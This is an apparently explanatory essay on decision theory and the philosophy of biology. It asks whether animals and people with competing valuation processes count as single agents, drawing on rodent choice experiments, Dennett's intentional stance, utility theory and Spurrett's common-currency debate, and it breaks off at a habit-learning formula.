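# Whether organisms and people are straightforward agents when several valuation processes compete

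## What it would take to be a straightforward agent

In decision theory, an agent is something whose choices fit a single ordering of outcomes from most to least preferred. Economists apply this description to consumers and firms, biologists apply it to foraging animals, and philosophers have long treated adult humans as the model case. But animals and people choose through several internal valuation processes, mechanisms that each rank or score options and push behaviour towards the options that come out highest. Two of these processes can rank the same option differently, and it is then unclear whether the animal or person as a whole has an ordering.

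A hungry, thirsty mouse smells a cat nearby. It can forage, drink or hide, but only one at a time, and it forages. We would ordinarily say that the mouse preferred food. Another description is that activity in its hunger circuits was strong enough at that moment to override its thirst and fear circuits, and that "the mouse preferred food" only loosely describes the outcome. Does foraging then express the mouse's preference, or that of one of several processes in the mouse?

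Experimenters have recreated parts of this predicament in the laboratory. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, placed hungry and thirsty mice in front of two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. The direction of a mouse's first lick after an odour cue determined its reward. Aristotle posed the puzzle behind the experiment when he asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink (later philosophers used a donkey instead, known as Buridan's ass). The mice took the same reward many times in a row and then switched suddenly. They did not get stuck, satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, or serve the larger need until the two were level and then alternate. Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better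 than its levels of need did. When the two needs were roughly in balance, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time.

Results vary when experiments add a predator threat. In *A hypothalamic-thalamostriatal circuit that controls approach-avoidance conflict in rats*, rats on restricted food froze more and sought food less when paper soaked in cat saliva lay near the food dish. In *The Grueneberg ganglion controls odor-driven food choices in mice under threat*, fasting mice did not freeze when they smelled mountain lion urine on food they could not reach; the paper concludes that the opportunity to eat overrules fear. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, a mock predator charged with noise and lights whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line. Sated mice almost stopped collecting food, while hungry mice collected more than sated mice did.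 These findings need not conflict, because the species, threats and degree of hunger differed, but they count against a rule that safety always comes first.

The philosopher David Spurrett raised the general question in 2009, in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* He examined an argument, widespread in economics, behavioural ecology and neuroeconomics, that options can compete only if they have values on one common scale. He concluded that the strong form of the argument fails, and that this is a reason to reconsider whether complex living systems, including people, are "agents in any straightforward sense". The answer depends on what "agent" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

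### Three senses of "agent"

In the least demanding sense, which economists use, an agent is anything whose choices fit a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets the higher number. Don Ross, a philosopher of economics, describes the agent in *The Economic Agent* (2012) as simply "a reference point for ascription of a utility function". This definition doesn't mention a body, a brain or a feeling. Ross also denies that agents must match organisms one to one, and has argued that insects are better examples of economic agents than whole people are. The early economists of the nineteenth century assumed such a match because they thought of utility as a sensation that a human being had. Later economists stopped treating utility as a sensation, and on Ross's reading they no longer need to assume the match either.

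Biologists can describe a pattern in an organism's choices in terms of fitness, the organism's expected contribution to later generations, which natural selection tends to increase. If the mouse always made the move that did most for its fitness, its behaviour would have a single ordering whichever circuit produced the move. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, accepts that selection gives a good general reason to look for such orderings. He adds that behavioural ecology, the field that studies what behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction, has succeeded in restricted domains such as foraging, where researchers measure a stand-in for fitness like the net rate of energy intake. One of the two areas where he finds the evidence weakest is how animals divide their effort among food, mates and avoiding predators, which includes the mouse's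 choice between food and hiding. Even a perfect fitness ordering would not be a ranking that the mouse itself held.

In a more demanding sense, an agent is a system whose represented values cause its behaviour. Some state inside it carries information about how good each option is, and the process that selects the action uses that information. A conventional chess program works this way. It generates a tree of possible positions, assigns a value to each, and uses those values to pick a move. Spurrett's contrasting case is the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but does not eat its own eggs while laying them. As it lays, it releases a hormone that inhibits movement of its mouth. An observer could describe the slug's behaviour with a ranking that puts its own eggs above a meal and a meal above nothing.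 The behaviour is orderly and good for the slug's fitness, but the slug produces it without representing the value of either offspring or food.

Philosophers of action usually think of an agent as something richer, a being that acts for reasons and makes plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intentional action, and intentional action in terms of acting for a reason. Davidson added that the beliefs and desires that make an action reasonable from the agent's point of view also cause it. Michael Bratman gave a separate role to intentions, which organise conduct over long periods and, he argued, do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their own motives and want some of them, and not others, to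 move them to act. These accounts fit people better than mice. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that beginning with human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

In practice, something can be an agent in one of these senses but not another. A person who deliberates carefully and plans years ahead may still make choices that no utility function fits, while the slug's behavior may fit one without the slug having a reason for anything it does.

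### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett denied that we have to look behind the behaviour at all. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. A mouse that has had no water since yesterday ought to want water, and if it has drunk from the left-hand spout before, it ought to believe that water is on the left, so it will probably lick the left-hand spout.

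Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). He applied the strategy to people, most mammals, a clam that keeps its shell shut until danger has passed and, with some irony, thermostats.

For Dennett, being describable in terms of beliefs and desires is not enough to make something an agent. A lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but he excluded it because the description adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. One objection is that agency then depends on the observer's ignorance. Dennett considered a thought experiment of Robert Nozick's, in which Martians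 can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. He argued that the Martians would still miss an objective pattern: countless different movements, by different people, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires groups those movements together. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

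Dennett did not think the intentional stance works perfectly. It starts from an ideal of full rationality and revises downwards, and it gives no stable answer when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves. He said that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has, and compared them to a partly melted audio amplifier whose wiring diagram nobody can draw. An organism whose valuation processes conflict could therefore fall short of agency even by this lenient standard, if the conflict disrupted the pattern in its behaviour badly enough.

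Dennett also distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the language of belief and desire picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he regarded as beyond serious doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces the behaviour. He thought some version of this would prove correct, but he called the reasons for it less than overwhelming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the causal theory of action are stricter and allow talk of mental states only where the system has the right internal states with the right content.

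### Preferences, utility functions and the money pump

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which somebody ranks one thing against another. X ≻ Y means that X is preferred to Y, X ~ Y means indifference between them, and X ≽ Y means that X is at least as good as Y, which covers both cases. Decision theorists usually impose two axioms on preferences.

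- Completeness: for any two options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both, which is indifference).
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

A utility function u represents the preferences when X ≻ Y holds if and only if u(X) > u(Y). If the mouse prefers foraging to drinking, drinking to hiding, and foraging to hiding, we can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. Foraging gets 3, drinking 2 and hiding 1, which reproduces every preference. Scores of 100, 7 and 0 would also work, because only the order matters. The score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the mouse wants food three times as much as it wants to hide.

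If the mouse instead prefers hiding to foraging, and its other preferences stay the same, its preferences form the cycle forage ≻ drink ≻ hide ≻ forage. No utility function can represent them, because it would need u(forage) > u(drink) > u(hide) > u(forage), and u(forage) can't be greater than itself.

Ordinary tastes can produce cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who chooses less sugar for health reasons when the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The example may be relevant to animals with several valuation processes, because concern for health decides two of the comparisons and taste decides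 the third.

The usual objection to a cycle, apart from the missing numbers, is the money pump. Suppose a chooser with the circular preferences above starts with foraging. Somebody offers to exchange it for hiding at a small fee, and the chooser pays because it prefers hiding. It then pays the same fee to exchange hiding for drinking, and again to exchange drinking for foraging. It is back where it began, three fees poorer. In Gustafsson's version, taken from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract swaps, and the professor ends up with the original contract and a loss of $60.

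The money pump argument assumes that the options can be combined with something like money, and that the chooser would always give up some positive amount to make a preferred exchange, whatever has gone before. It also assumes that the chooser takes each offer as it comes. A chooser who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. Drinking would lead to foraging again, having given something up, which is worse than hiding, so it makes sense to accept the first exchange and refuse the second. Gustafsson concedes that foresight blocks the standard pump, but argues that other versions work even against a chooser who looks ahead. In any case, the money pump is an argument about what rational preferences must be like, so it does not show that a mouse or a person cannot have cyclic preferences.

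To find out whether an organism or person is a straightforward agent, a researcher has to infer its preferences from its behaviour. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a chooser takes when other options are available, with no claim about inner states. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice in this way and dropping the older notion of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Critics such as Daniel Hausman reply that choices also depend on beliefs. A mouse that hides may rank safety above food, or it may have mistaken a harmless smell for a cat's, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. Whether choices look consistent also depends on how the options are described. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there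 is also an orange. She looks inconsistent only if "an apple" and "the last piece of fruit" count as the same option. Ross's view is between Samuelson's and Hausman's, and close to Dennett's. He holds that revealed preferences are real to the extent that they improve explanations and predictions of behaviour.

### Three conditions

A straightforward agent, then, is a system that meets three conditions.

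1. One bearer: the organism itself has the preferences, as opposed to some part of it or some group to which it belongs.
2. One stable ordering: its choices fit a single complete and transitive ordering.
3. One valuing process: a single process ranks the options, and that process produces the choices.

The list is an aid to explanation, not a definition from Spurrett, Ross or Dennett. It makes "straightforward" definite enough to test and allows for an organism that fails in one respect but not in others.

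An agent's ordering of outcomes can be stable even when its choices change. A mouse that eats until it is full and then drinks has not changed its ordering, because food for a hungry mouse and food for a sated one are different outcomes. The ordering is unstable if it shifts while needs, information and options stay the same. The sudden switches that Richman and colleagues observed look like such a shift, but a stable ordering could also produce them. A mouse for which food and water were equally good could take either, and a small penalty for switching would explain why it stayed with the same one for so long.

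The disputed requirement is that an agent have a single valuing process. On the intentional stance, an organism with one stable ordering is already an agent, however many processes produced its choices. Ross requires even less, because his reference point for a utility function need not be an organism. As an objection to both views, one can imagine two mice that have so far chosen alike, one through a single comparison of values and the other through a balance among separate circuits for hunger, thirst and fear. A drug that silenced the fear circuit might leave the second mouse with quite different rankings, while the first would merely lose one input to its comparison. Dennett could answer that this is a difference in behaviour, and that a good enough intentional description would have to cover it. The dispute then depends largely on how wide a range of circumstances the pattern has to hold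 in. But those who insist on a single valuing process have usually had a more direct reason, which is that they thought orderly choice was impossible without a common scale of value.

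## The argument that choice requires a single scale of value

In 1996 Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied how rats choose between rewards, wrote that for orderly choice to be possible, the utility of all competing resources "must be represented ...". Ten years earlier the behavioural ecologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston had written that anyone explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage must find a "common currency" for comparing the costs and benefits of different actions. Spurrett quotes both statements and points out that they are about different things, though they look like versions of one argument. Shizgal and Conover's claim was about what goes on inside a rat, while McNamara and Houston's was about what a scientist needs in order to explain behaviour. The latter could be true of an animal with nothing like a scale of value in its head.

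### Patterns and mechanisms

A common currency is a single quantity that every option has in some amount, so that the amounts rank the options. Spurrett sorts claims about common currencies by what the currency is supposed to explain. An animal has an ultimate currency if its choices roughly fit a single ranking of its options, whatever mechanism produces them. A proximal currency is part of the mechanism and consists of represented values that help to select the action, like the scores a chess program gives to positions.

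An ultimate currency can be evolutionary, measuring fitness, or subjective, measuring the individual's own utility as its choices reveal it. The two often differ. People choose to have sex using contraceptives, and laboratory animals will work for calorie-free sweeteners. Fitness also explains things that an individual's rewards do not. In many bird species, clutch size is close to the number of eggs that would maximise the parents' lifetime reproductive success, but there is little reason to think that rewarding or punishing a particular bird could change how many eggs it lays.

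A subjective currency is a weaker requirement, because an animal's choices only have to be consistent, not good for its fitness. Having one amounts to meeting the condition that a straightforward agent has one stable ordering. A proximal currency that covered all of an animal's options would largely meet the condition of one valuing process. The question is whether an animal with a subjective currency must also have a proximal one.

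### The argument step by step

Scientists have defended proximal currencies in three ways. Some infer them from orderly behaviour, some from how bodies and nervous systems have to work, and some claim to have observed them directly in the brain. The first two approaches combine into a general argument, which we can reconstruct from Spurrett's 2014 paper and the authors he quotes.

1. An animal has one body, and many actions make incompatible demands on it, so something has to settle which action it performs.
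2. Settling this in an orderly way requires a comparison of the options.
3. Comparing unlike options, such as food and safety, requires a single scale on which both have a value.
4. The mechanism that selects the action must therefore represent that scale.

The argument starts with the physiologist Charles Sherrington in 1906. A limb cannot bend and straighten at once, and trying to do both could injure it. Sherrington argued that the nerve pathways for competing reflexes converge on a "final common path" before they reach the muscles, and that only one reflex gains control of this path, rather than a mixture of them. Spurrett cites the ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly for a later version of the argument, in which such a bottleneck makes it more likely that a unified representation of value helps decide what gets through.

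Spurrett explains in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* why nearly all animals have such bottlenecks. He asks us to imagine an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with one appendage for drinking, another for putting food in its mouth and another for scratching its head. Its actions would hardly ever compete, but it would be enormous and would carry around many parts it rarely used. Real animals use the same limbs for walking, scratching, climbing and hitting, so a dog can't walk and scratch at the same time.

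But an animal doesn't always have to choose between the things it wants. Papineau (2004) observes in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* that if an animal can eat and watch for predators at the same time, hunger and anxiety can both direct its behaviour. Mating chimpanzees sometimes suppress their copulation cries, which suggests that they are pursuing sex and avoiding detection at once. Papineau thinks one motive needs to take over completely only when the motives press for incompatible behaviour.

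Even where there is a bottleneck, it may not work by comparing values. Spurrett lists several alternatives. An animal might settle conflicts between reflexes with further reflexes, wired into a hierarchy. It might switch between broad modes such as resting, foraging and fleeing, each with its own way of using the body. One could also build a robot that looked up the winner of every conflict in a table. A representation of value could affect behaviour through a final common path, but the path is no evidence that the animal has such a representation.

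### Sugar and brain stimulation

Spurrett's *Affording Affordances* describes the experiments on which Shizgal and Conover based their claim. Rats chose between two levers. One might deliver brain stimulation reward, a train of electrical pulses to the brain that rats will work to get, while the other delivered an infusion of sugar solution. The experimenters varied the length of the trains and the size of the infusions, and sometimes had a single lever deliver both rewards. The rats' choices were sensitive to the value of the reward they gave up, and they valued a combination of the two rewards at roughly the sum of their separate values.

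Suppose, using invented numbers, that a long train of stimulation pulses is worth 5 to a rat, a short train 3, and a sip of sugar solution 3. The rat takes the long train over either the short train or the sip alone, but gives it up for the two together, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. A rule that always put stimulation first could not produce these choices, because the long train contains more stimulation than the bundle. A rule that always put sugar first couldn't either, because the rat would have taken the sip over the long train.

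The experiments are good evidence for a subjective ultimate currency that covers these two rewards. They also make a proximal currency plausible, since actually adding up values is the most obvious way to make choices that fit a sum of values. But this inference to the best explanation cannot establish the "must" in Shizgal and Conover's sentence, which would require showing that no other mechanism could produce the same choices. The experiments also tested a narrow range of options. A rat that weighs sugar against stimulation on one scale may or may not use that scale to weigh sugar against the threat of a cat, and conflicts of that sort were the reason for doubting that the mouse in the opening example had a single ordering.

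### Order without a common scale

The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* is a counterexample to the claim that orderly selection requires comparison, because its egg-laying hormone keeps it from eating its own eggs. In *Affording Affordances*, Spurrett adds that the hormone stops the slug from eating at all, so a slug that lays its eggs next to a good meal misses the meal. This is somewhat wasteful, because an animal that assigned values to both could eat the meal and leave the eggs.

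The roboticist Rodney Brooks designed robots on a similar principle, which he called subsumption. One layer of a robot's control system overrides another under certain conditions, and neither layer calculates what any behaviour is worth. Brooks argued that such systems could behave intelligently without representations, and Spurrett notes that this would rule out representations of value too.

A chooser can also compare options without a common scale. For example, an animal might follow the rule "safety first, then food". Given two feeding sites, it goes to the safer one, however little food is there. It goes to the one with more food only if the sites are equally safe. This rule is called lexical because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The rule ranks any two sites and never produces a cycle. But it contains no exchange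 rate between food and safety, because no amount of food makes up for even the smallest loss of safety.

A defender of the single scale could reply that we can still describe the animal with a utility function. Suppose it distinguishes three levels of safety, s = 0, 1 or 2, and ten levels of food, f = 0 to 9. Then this function reproduces all its choices:

u = 10s + f

The safest kind of site scores 20 even with no food, while a moderately safe site with the most food scores 19. The counting method from the previous section produces a utility function for any complete and transitive ordering of finitely many options. The 10 in the formula is just big enough to prevent food from ever outweighing safety, and we would have to replace it with 100 if the animal distinguished a hundred levels of food. It therefore doesn't mean that the animal regards a step of safety as worth ten steps of food.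 The animal can also choose without calculating u, by checking safety and then, if necessary, food.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used a lexical ordering to show that there may be no utility function if the quantities are continuous. In a simple version of the proof, safety can take any value between 0 and 1, and a site either has food or has none.

- Suppose some function u did represent the animal's preferences. At each level of safety, a site with food is better than a site without it, so there is a gap between their two utilities.
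- The gaps for two different levels of safety can't overlap, because the safer site without food still beats the less safe site with food.
- Every gap on the number line contains at least one fraction, so every level of safety would have a fraction of its own.
- But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, since we can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list and cannot do this for all the numbers. So no such function exists.

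The proof shows that a chooser can have complete and transitive preferences that no single numerical scale can represent. It doesn't show that any actual animal lacks a utility function, because a real animal can distinguish only a limited number of levels of safety.

Shizgal and Conover might object that they meant something else by order. On Spurrett's reading, they use "orderly choice" to mean choice that efficiently trades off gains and costs of different kinds and sizes, which an animal with a lexical rule never does. If so, the slug and the lexical rule are not counterexamples. But the argument then applies only to animals that make such trade-offs, so it cannot show that every animal that chooses needs a common scale. It also depends on the assumption that no mechanism could approximate the right trade-offs without representing values, which is the point in dispute.

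Spurrett compares the disagreement about this last step to older disputes about belief. Realists think that some state in the brain represents the strength of motivation. Eliminativists such as Brooks deny that the brain contains or needs such states. Attributionists hold, as Dennett does about belief, that patterns in behaviour justify talk of value, which need not describe the mechanism. Most economists treat utility this way. An attributionist can accept all of Shizgal and Conover's observations without inferring anything about what happens inside the rat.

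### Options that share no scale

A lexical rule at least has a fixed order of priorities. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that everyday human choice often lacks even a fixed order. They hold that we can compare options only with respect to a "covering value", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for a standard that is relevant in a particular context, such as how good a candidate would be as a teacher. The covering value can change when our goals or circumstances change, and in their view there is no higher value, like utility or happiness, by which we can compare all the covering values.

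Their main example is a university department choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A is the better researcher, with an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 compared with Candidate B's 40, but B is the better teacher, with an average rating of 7 out of 10 compared with A's 4. If there is no common scale of academic quality, it makes no sense to ask whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

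They accept that people make trade-offs. Extraversion and conscientiousness might both make someone a better teacher, and more of one could make up for less of the other. In their hypothetical example, an increase of one standard deviation in extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. The weights would be different for research, where conscientiousness might count for more. Each covering value, such as teaching or research, has its own set of weights, whereas almost all conventional models of choice have only one set.

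When several covering values matter at once, Walasek and Brown see two ways to choose. The department can decide by one value alone, or it can count the values on which each candidate wins. Counting produces a draw with two candidates and two values, and with more candidates and values it can produce inconsistent choices, a problem they connect to Arrow's theorem about combining rankings.

If they are right, people can choose between unlike options without a common scale, but their choices won't always be orderly. People would then meet neither the condition of one stable ordering nor that of one valuing process. This conclusion is more radical than the one from the lexical rule, which preserves a single ordering.

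Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that no universal scale exists. Instead they argue that various puzzles are easier to explain without one. For example, people value things like health and safety inconsistently, and their preference between two options can depend on which other options are on offer. Some of their evidence is also compatible with a single scale. They cite a finding that what people will pay to relieve pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, but someone with a single utility function could also pay more when richer, because each pound would matter less. They note that we may prefer a sorbet when thirsty and fries when hungry, but as with the mouse that eats and then drinks, a stable ordering allows for this, because having a sorbet when thirsty is a different outcome from having one when hungry. Finally, they predict from a thought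 experiment that irrelevant options will stop affecting people's choice between two smartphones if an experimenter tells them that battery life is what matters. A supporter of the single scale could expect the same result, because the instruction makes the decision much simpler.

Walasek and Brown also raise a difficulty themselves. Under many simple rules for choosing, the chooser compares options on the most important feature first and looks at others only to break a tie. Deciding which feature is most important seems to require a further standard. They reply that without a common scale, the order must come from somewhere else. A recent question, a strong smell or a habit could set the order without measuring anything, but then we would have no reason to expect it to stay the same from one occasion to the next.

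### Why a common scale might still pay

A common scale might be useful even if it is not necessary. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) defends this weaker claim, that "preferences enable efficient action selection". By preferences he means internal states that represent the values of available actions in a proximal currency, rather than patterns in behaviour. An animal selects actions efficiently if it achieves many of its goals, whatever they are, using few resources.

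An animal with 20 possible actions would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 rules if it used a separate rule to choose between each pair. If it gave each action a value instead, it would need only 20 values. A new action would require one more value instead of 20 more rules. Separate rules can also form a cycle, in which the animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and this can't happen if each action has a single value.

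A system of values needs fewer entries than pairwise rules, but no fewer than a fixed ranking, because a ranked list of 20 actions also has only 20 entries. Values are more flexible than a fixed ranking, though. When an animal becomes dehydrated, every action likely to lead to water should become more attractive, and a system of values can make this adjustment without a new rule for each comparison. Under a fixed ranking, the animal would keep putting the same actions first. Spurrett says that fixed rankings "leave money on the table", because an animal that follows one can't accept a tiny loss of one good in exchange for a large amount of another.

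Trade-offs of this kind are common in an animal's life. A trip to a waterhole uses energy and time, risks an encounter with a predator, and means giving up whatever else the animal could have done. It may provide food or a mate as well as water. Spurrett argues that no concrete quantity, such as calories, could serve as the currency for comparing these, because the scarcest resource may be energy at one moment and water or time at another. He remarks that people who aren't poor are more likely to be short of time than money when they buy groceries. He concludes that the currency must be more abstract, and calls it utility.

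Spurrett accepts that many animals probably simplify the problem by switching between modes, such as foraging and defending a territory, but he thinks values are still useful. Within a mode, the animal has to choose between better and worse options. Herring gulls, for instance, prefer to brood some eggs over others, depending on their size, shape, position, colour and texture. An animal also has to weigh harms and benefits when deciding when to change modes. For example, it has to balance the risk of being eaten if it flees too late against the risk of going hungry if it flees too readily.

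He also considers an objection based on Brooks's slogan that the world is "its own best representation". An animal that can look at its surroundings may not need to build a model of them. Spurrett replies that the surroundings contain the water but not the fact that this animal needs water more than food right now. He adds that a representation of value could be as simple as a stronger or weaker signal in the circuits that already control a movement, and cites recordings from monkeys in which signals for an eye movement varied with the expected reward.

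None of this makes a common scale inevitable. Values take substantial resources to compute and keep up to date, so Spurrett expects evolution to favour them only where the benefits justify those resources and a suitable mechanism can evolve. He exempts body parts with only one use. They can work like a car's airbag, which opens when a sensor detects a crash and doesn't have to compete with anything.

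### Whether most animals need values

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, thinks that simpler mechanisms are enough for most animals. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) sets out and replies to the case Sterelny made in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Sterelny begins with belief. An animal that reacts to a single cue is easy to deceive. Some predators attract fireflies by imitating the flashes of a potential mate. An animal can therefore benefit from combining many cues into something like a belief about what is really there. But Sterelny argues that the same pressure does not exist inside the body, because all the parts of an organism benefit from its reproductive success and so have nothing to gain by deceiving each other. Natural selection should therefore make signals of need clear and reliable.

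Sterelny thinks such signals can drive behaviour directly. Thirst makes an animal drink, and if thirst conflicts with another drive, a built-in hierarchy determines which comes first. He asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of on the sensation of thirst. He sees some advantages to preferences, such as coping with new needs and choosing from a large repertoire of behaviour. But he attributes preferences only to hominids and perhaps a few other species, and he doubts that even humans have completed the change from drives to preferences.

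Spurrett replies first that an honest signal can still be unclear. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Information about temperature comes from several kinds of receptor spread unevenly over the body. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. Something has to combine these signals before the animal can tell whether it needs to warm up. In *The Descent of Preferences* he also questions the assumption of harmony, since even the genes in one individual don't have exactly the same interests.

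Spurrett's second reply is that an animal with perfect information about its needs would still not know what to do. A cold animal might shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one might drink, but it might also eat, because almost all food contains water. Each option has different costs and risks, and being slightly hungry on many occasions is nowhere near as bad as being eaten once. This seems the more damaging objection, because it holds even if Sterelny is right about reliable signals. A fixed hierarchy may work well enough in many situations, but it will be inefficient wherever the best action depends on the size of each need and risk.

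Part of the disagreement is about words. For Sterelny, preferences involve representing a goal and reasoning about how to reach it. Spurrett requires only that something in the animal represents the value of its actions. In *The Descent of Preferences* he concedes that if a drive represents how strong a need is, it does much the same job as what he calls a preference. Papineau also doubts that there is a sharp boundary between drives and preferences. Sterelny associates preferences with learning new wants, but many birds and mammals can do that. For example, an animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food may come to value reaching the landmark itself. Papineau concludes that humans can value more things than other animals because they can represent more things, and that human motivation has no special structure.

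The remaining disagreement is about how rigid the hierarchy is. The evidence from the mice and rats in the previous section favours Spurrett, since hunger changed how the mice responded to a threat. He also observes that very hungry animals often accept risks that better-fed ones avoid. But he admits that this doesn't prove that a single system of values covers every alternative. A simple mechanism might make an animal flee when the danger passes some threshold, and hunger might raise the threshold. The animal would then respond to both needs without putting food and safety on a common scale.

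### Incomplete and noisy values

Spurrett's *The Descent of Preferences* gives three reasons to doubt that real animals have complete or accurate systems of values. First, nervous systems save capacity by encoding differences from a changing baseline instead of absolute amounts. Cells in the retina, for example, respond to light relative to a recent average. If the brain encodes value in the same way, adding a poor option could shrink the represented difference between two better ones. Second, an animal with limited time may group its actions, choosing first between foraging and resting and only then between places to forage, without comparing every action in one group with every action in the other. Third, the brain probably doesn't store its values in one place. Several systems may have their own simplified copies, and these can conflict. Spurrett gives the example of an abstinent addict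 whose attention still turns to signs of the drug.

He suggests that the result may be "a patchwork of incomplete and variously chunked comparisons". An omnivore with an otherwise simple life might rank foods in great detail but have only crude ways of switching between foraging and other activities. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, he argues that even incomplete and noisy values benefit an animal if they lead it to do the right thing more often than it otherwise would.

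Spurrett supports this with a result from computer science. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation without any model of how the world works. It adjusts its tendencies by comparing the reward it receives with the reward it predicted. On some problems such a program can get close to the best possible solution. Spurrett infers that states resembling preferences could have evolved before states resembling beliefs. He warns that the comparison with animals has limits, because researchers often give these programs situations that are already classified and bodies that need no controlling.

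This defence weakens the original argument considerably. It explains why animals would benefit from having some proximal currencies, each covering part of their behaviour, but not why they would benefit from a single currency covering all of it. Spurrett's own account of the drawbacks of such currencies predicts gaps in what they cover. An animal with a good internal scale for foods and a separate threshold for danger could do very well without meeting the condition of having a single valuing process.

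Dennett took up the argument in *Comment on Spurrett* (2018). Spurrett had written *Affording Affordances* in response to Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which often uses the idea of affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers an animal. Spurrett complained that Dennett says little in the book about which of these opportunities an animal will take, and proposed preferences as the answer. Dennett agreed that an animal must be able to prioritise. He wrote that there has to be a functional bottleneck where the candidates get into "some real competition", although it is probably not in any one place in the brain. But he preferred to look at the competition and its outcomes rather than argue about whether this counts as representing the options in a common currency.

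Dennett thus accepts that actions compete but leaves open whether the winning action wins because of its value on a scale. This fits his view that a reliable pattern in behaviour is enough for belief and desire. Spurrett's position in *The Descent of Preferences* is fairly close. He says it would not matter much if someone described his representations as tracking instead, provided that something tracks the animal's needs and opportunities and affects what it does. Both care less about whether the signals should be called "representations" than about how widely the competition extends and what decides it.

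People often call dopamine the currency of reward. Dennett also took the word "currency" more literally and asked what neurons buy with it. He speculated that they might use it to grow more connections and so gain influence. No programmer assigns points to each option in the brain, so perhaps control comes from an economy among the neurons themselves. He offered this as a question rather than a theory. If something like it were true, what a circuit gained by winning a competition could differ from what the animal gained.

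Efficiency can be an argument for or against a single scale of value. Spurrett (2016), in *Common Currencies, Multiple Systems and Risk Cognition*, describes a long-standing tension between converting every option into one currency, which seems the best way to trade off unlike costs and benefits, and keeping separate systems, which avoids the inefficiencies of integration. Determining how far evolution has gone in either direction requires evidence about how brains assign values.

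## Several valuation processes in one brain

Research on the brain supports both sides of the argument about a common scale. Some experiments show that one animal can value the same action in several ways at once, and that damage to part of its brain changes which valuation guides its behaviour. In others, activity in a small region at the front of the brain tracked the value of rewards as different as money, food and the sight of an attractive face.

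### Pavlovian responses, habits and plans

Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, distinguish three kinds of valuation process, or controllers, that can direct an animal's behaviour.

A Pavlovian controller assigns values to a small set of responses that evolution has prepared, such as approaching a sign of food or withdrawing from a threat. Animals can learn to make these responses to new signs, but they can't acquire arbitrary new actions this way. A habit controller learns by trial and error and can attach a value to almost any action. A smoker's wish for a cigarette after every meal is a habit. A goal-directed controller, or planner, predicts an action's outcome and judges how good it would be now, as when someone chooses a dish at a new restaurant.

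These categories describe styles of computation. Rangel and colleagues warn that the controllers probably share parts of the brain, and that researchers still disagree about how many there are. They also argue that because other controllers can interrupt Pavlovian responses, these responses must be able to compete, and so must have something like a value. This is a narrower version of the argument that choice requires a single scale, and it has the same weakness, because a reflex that fires above some threshold can also lose a competition without having a value.

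The simplest model of habit learning uses one rule:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

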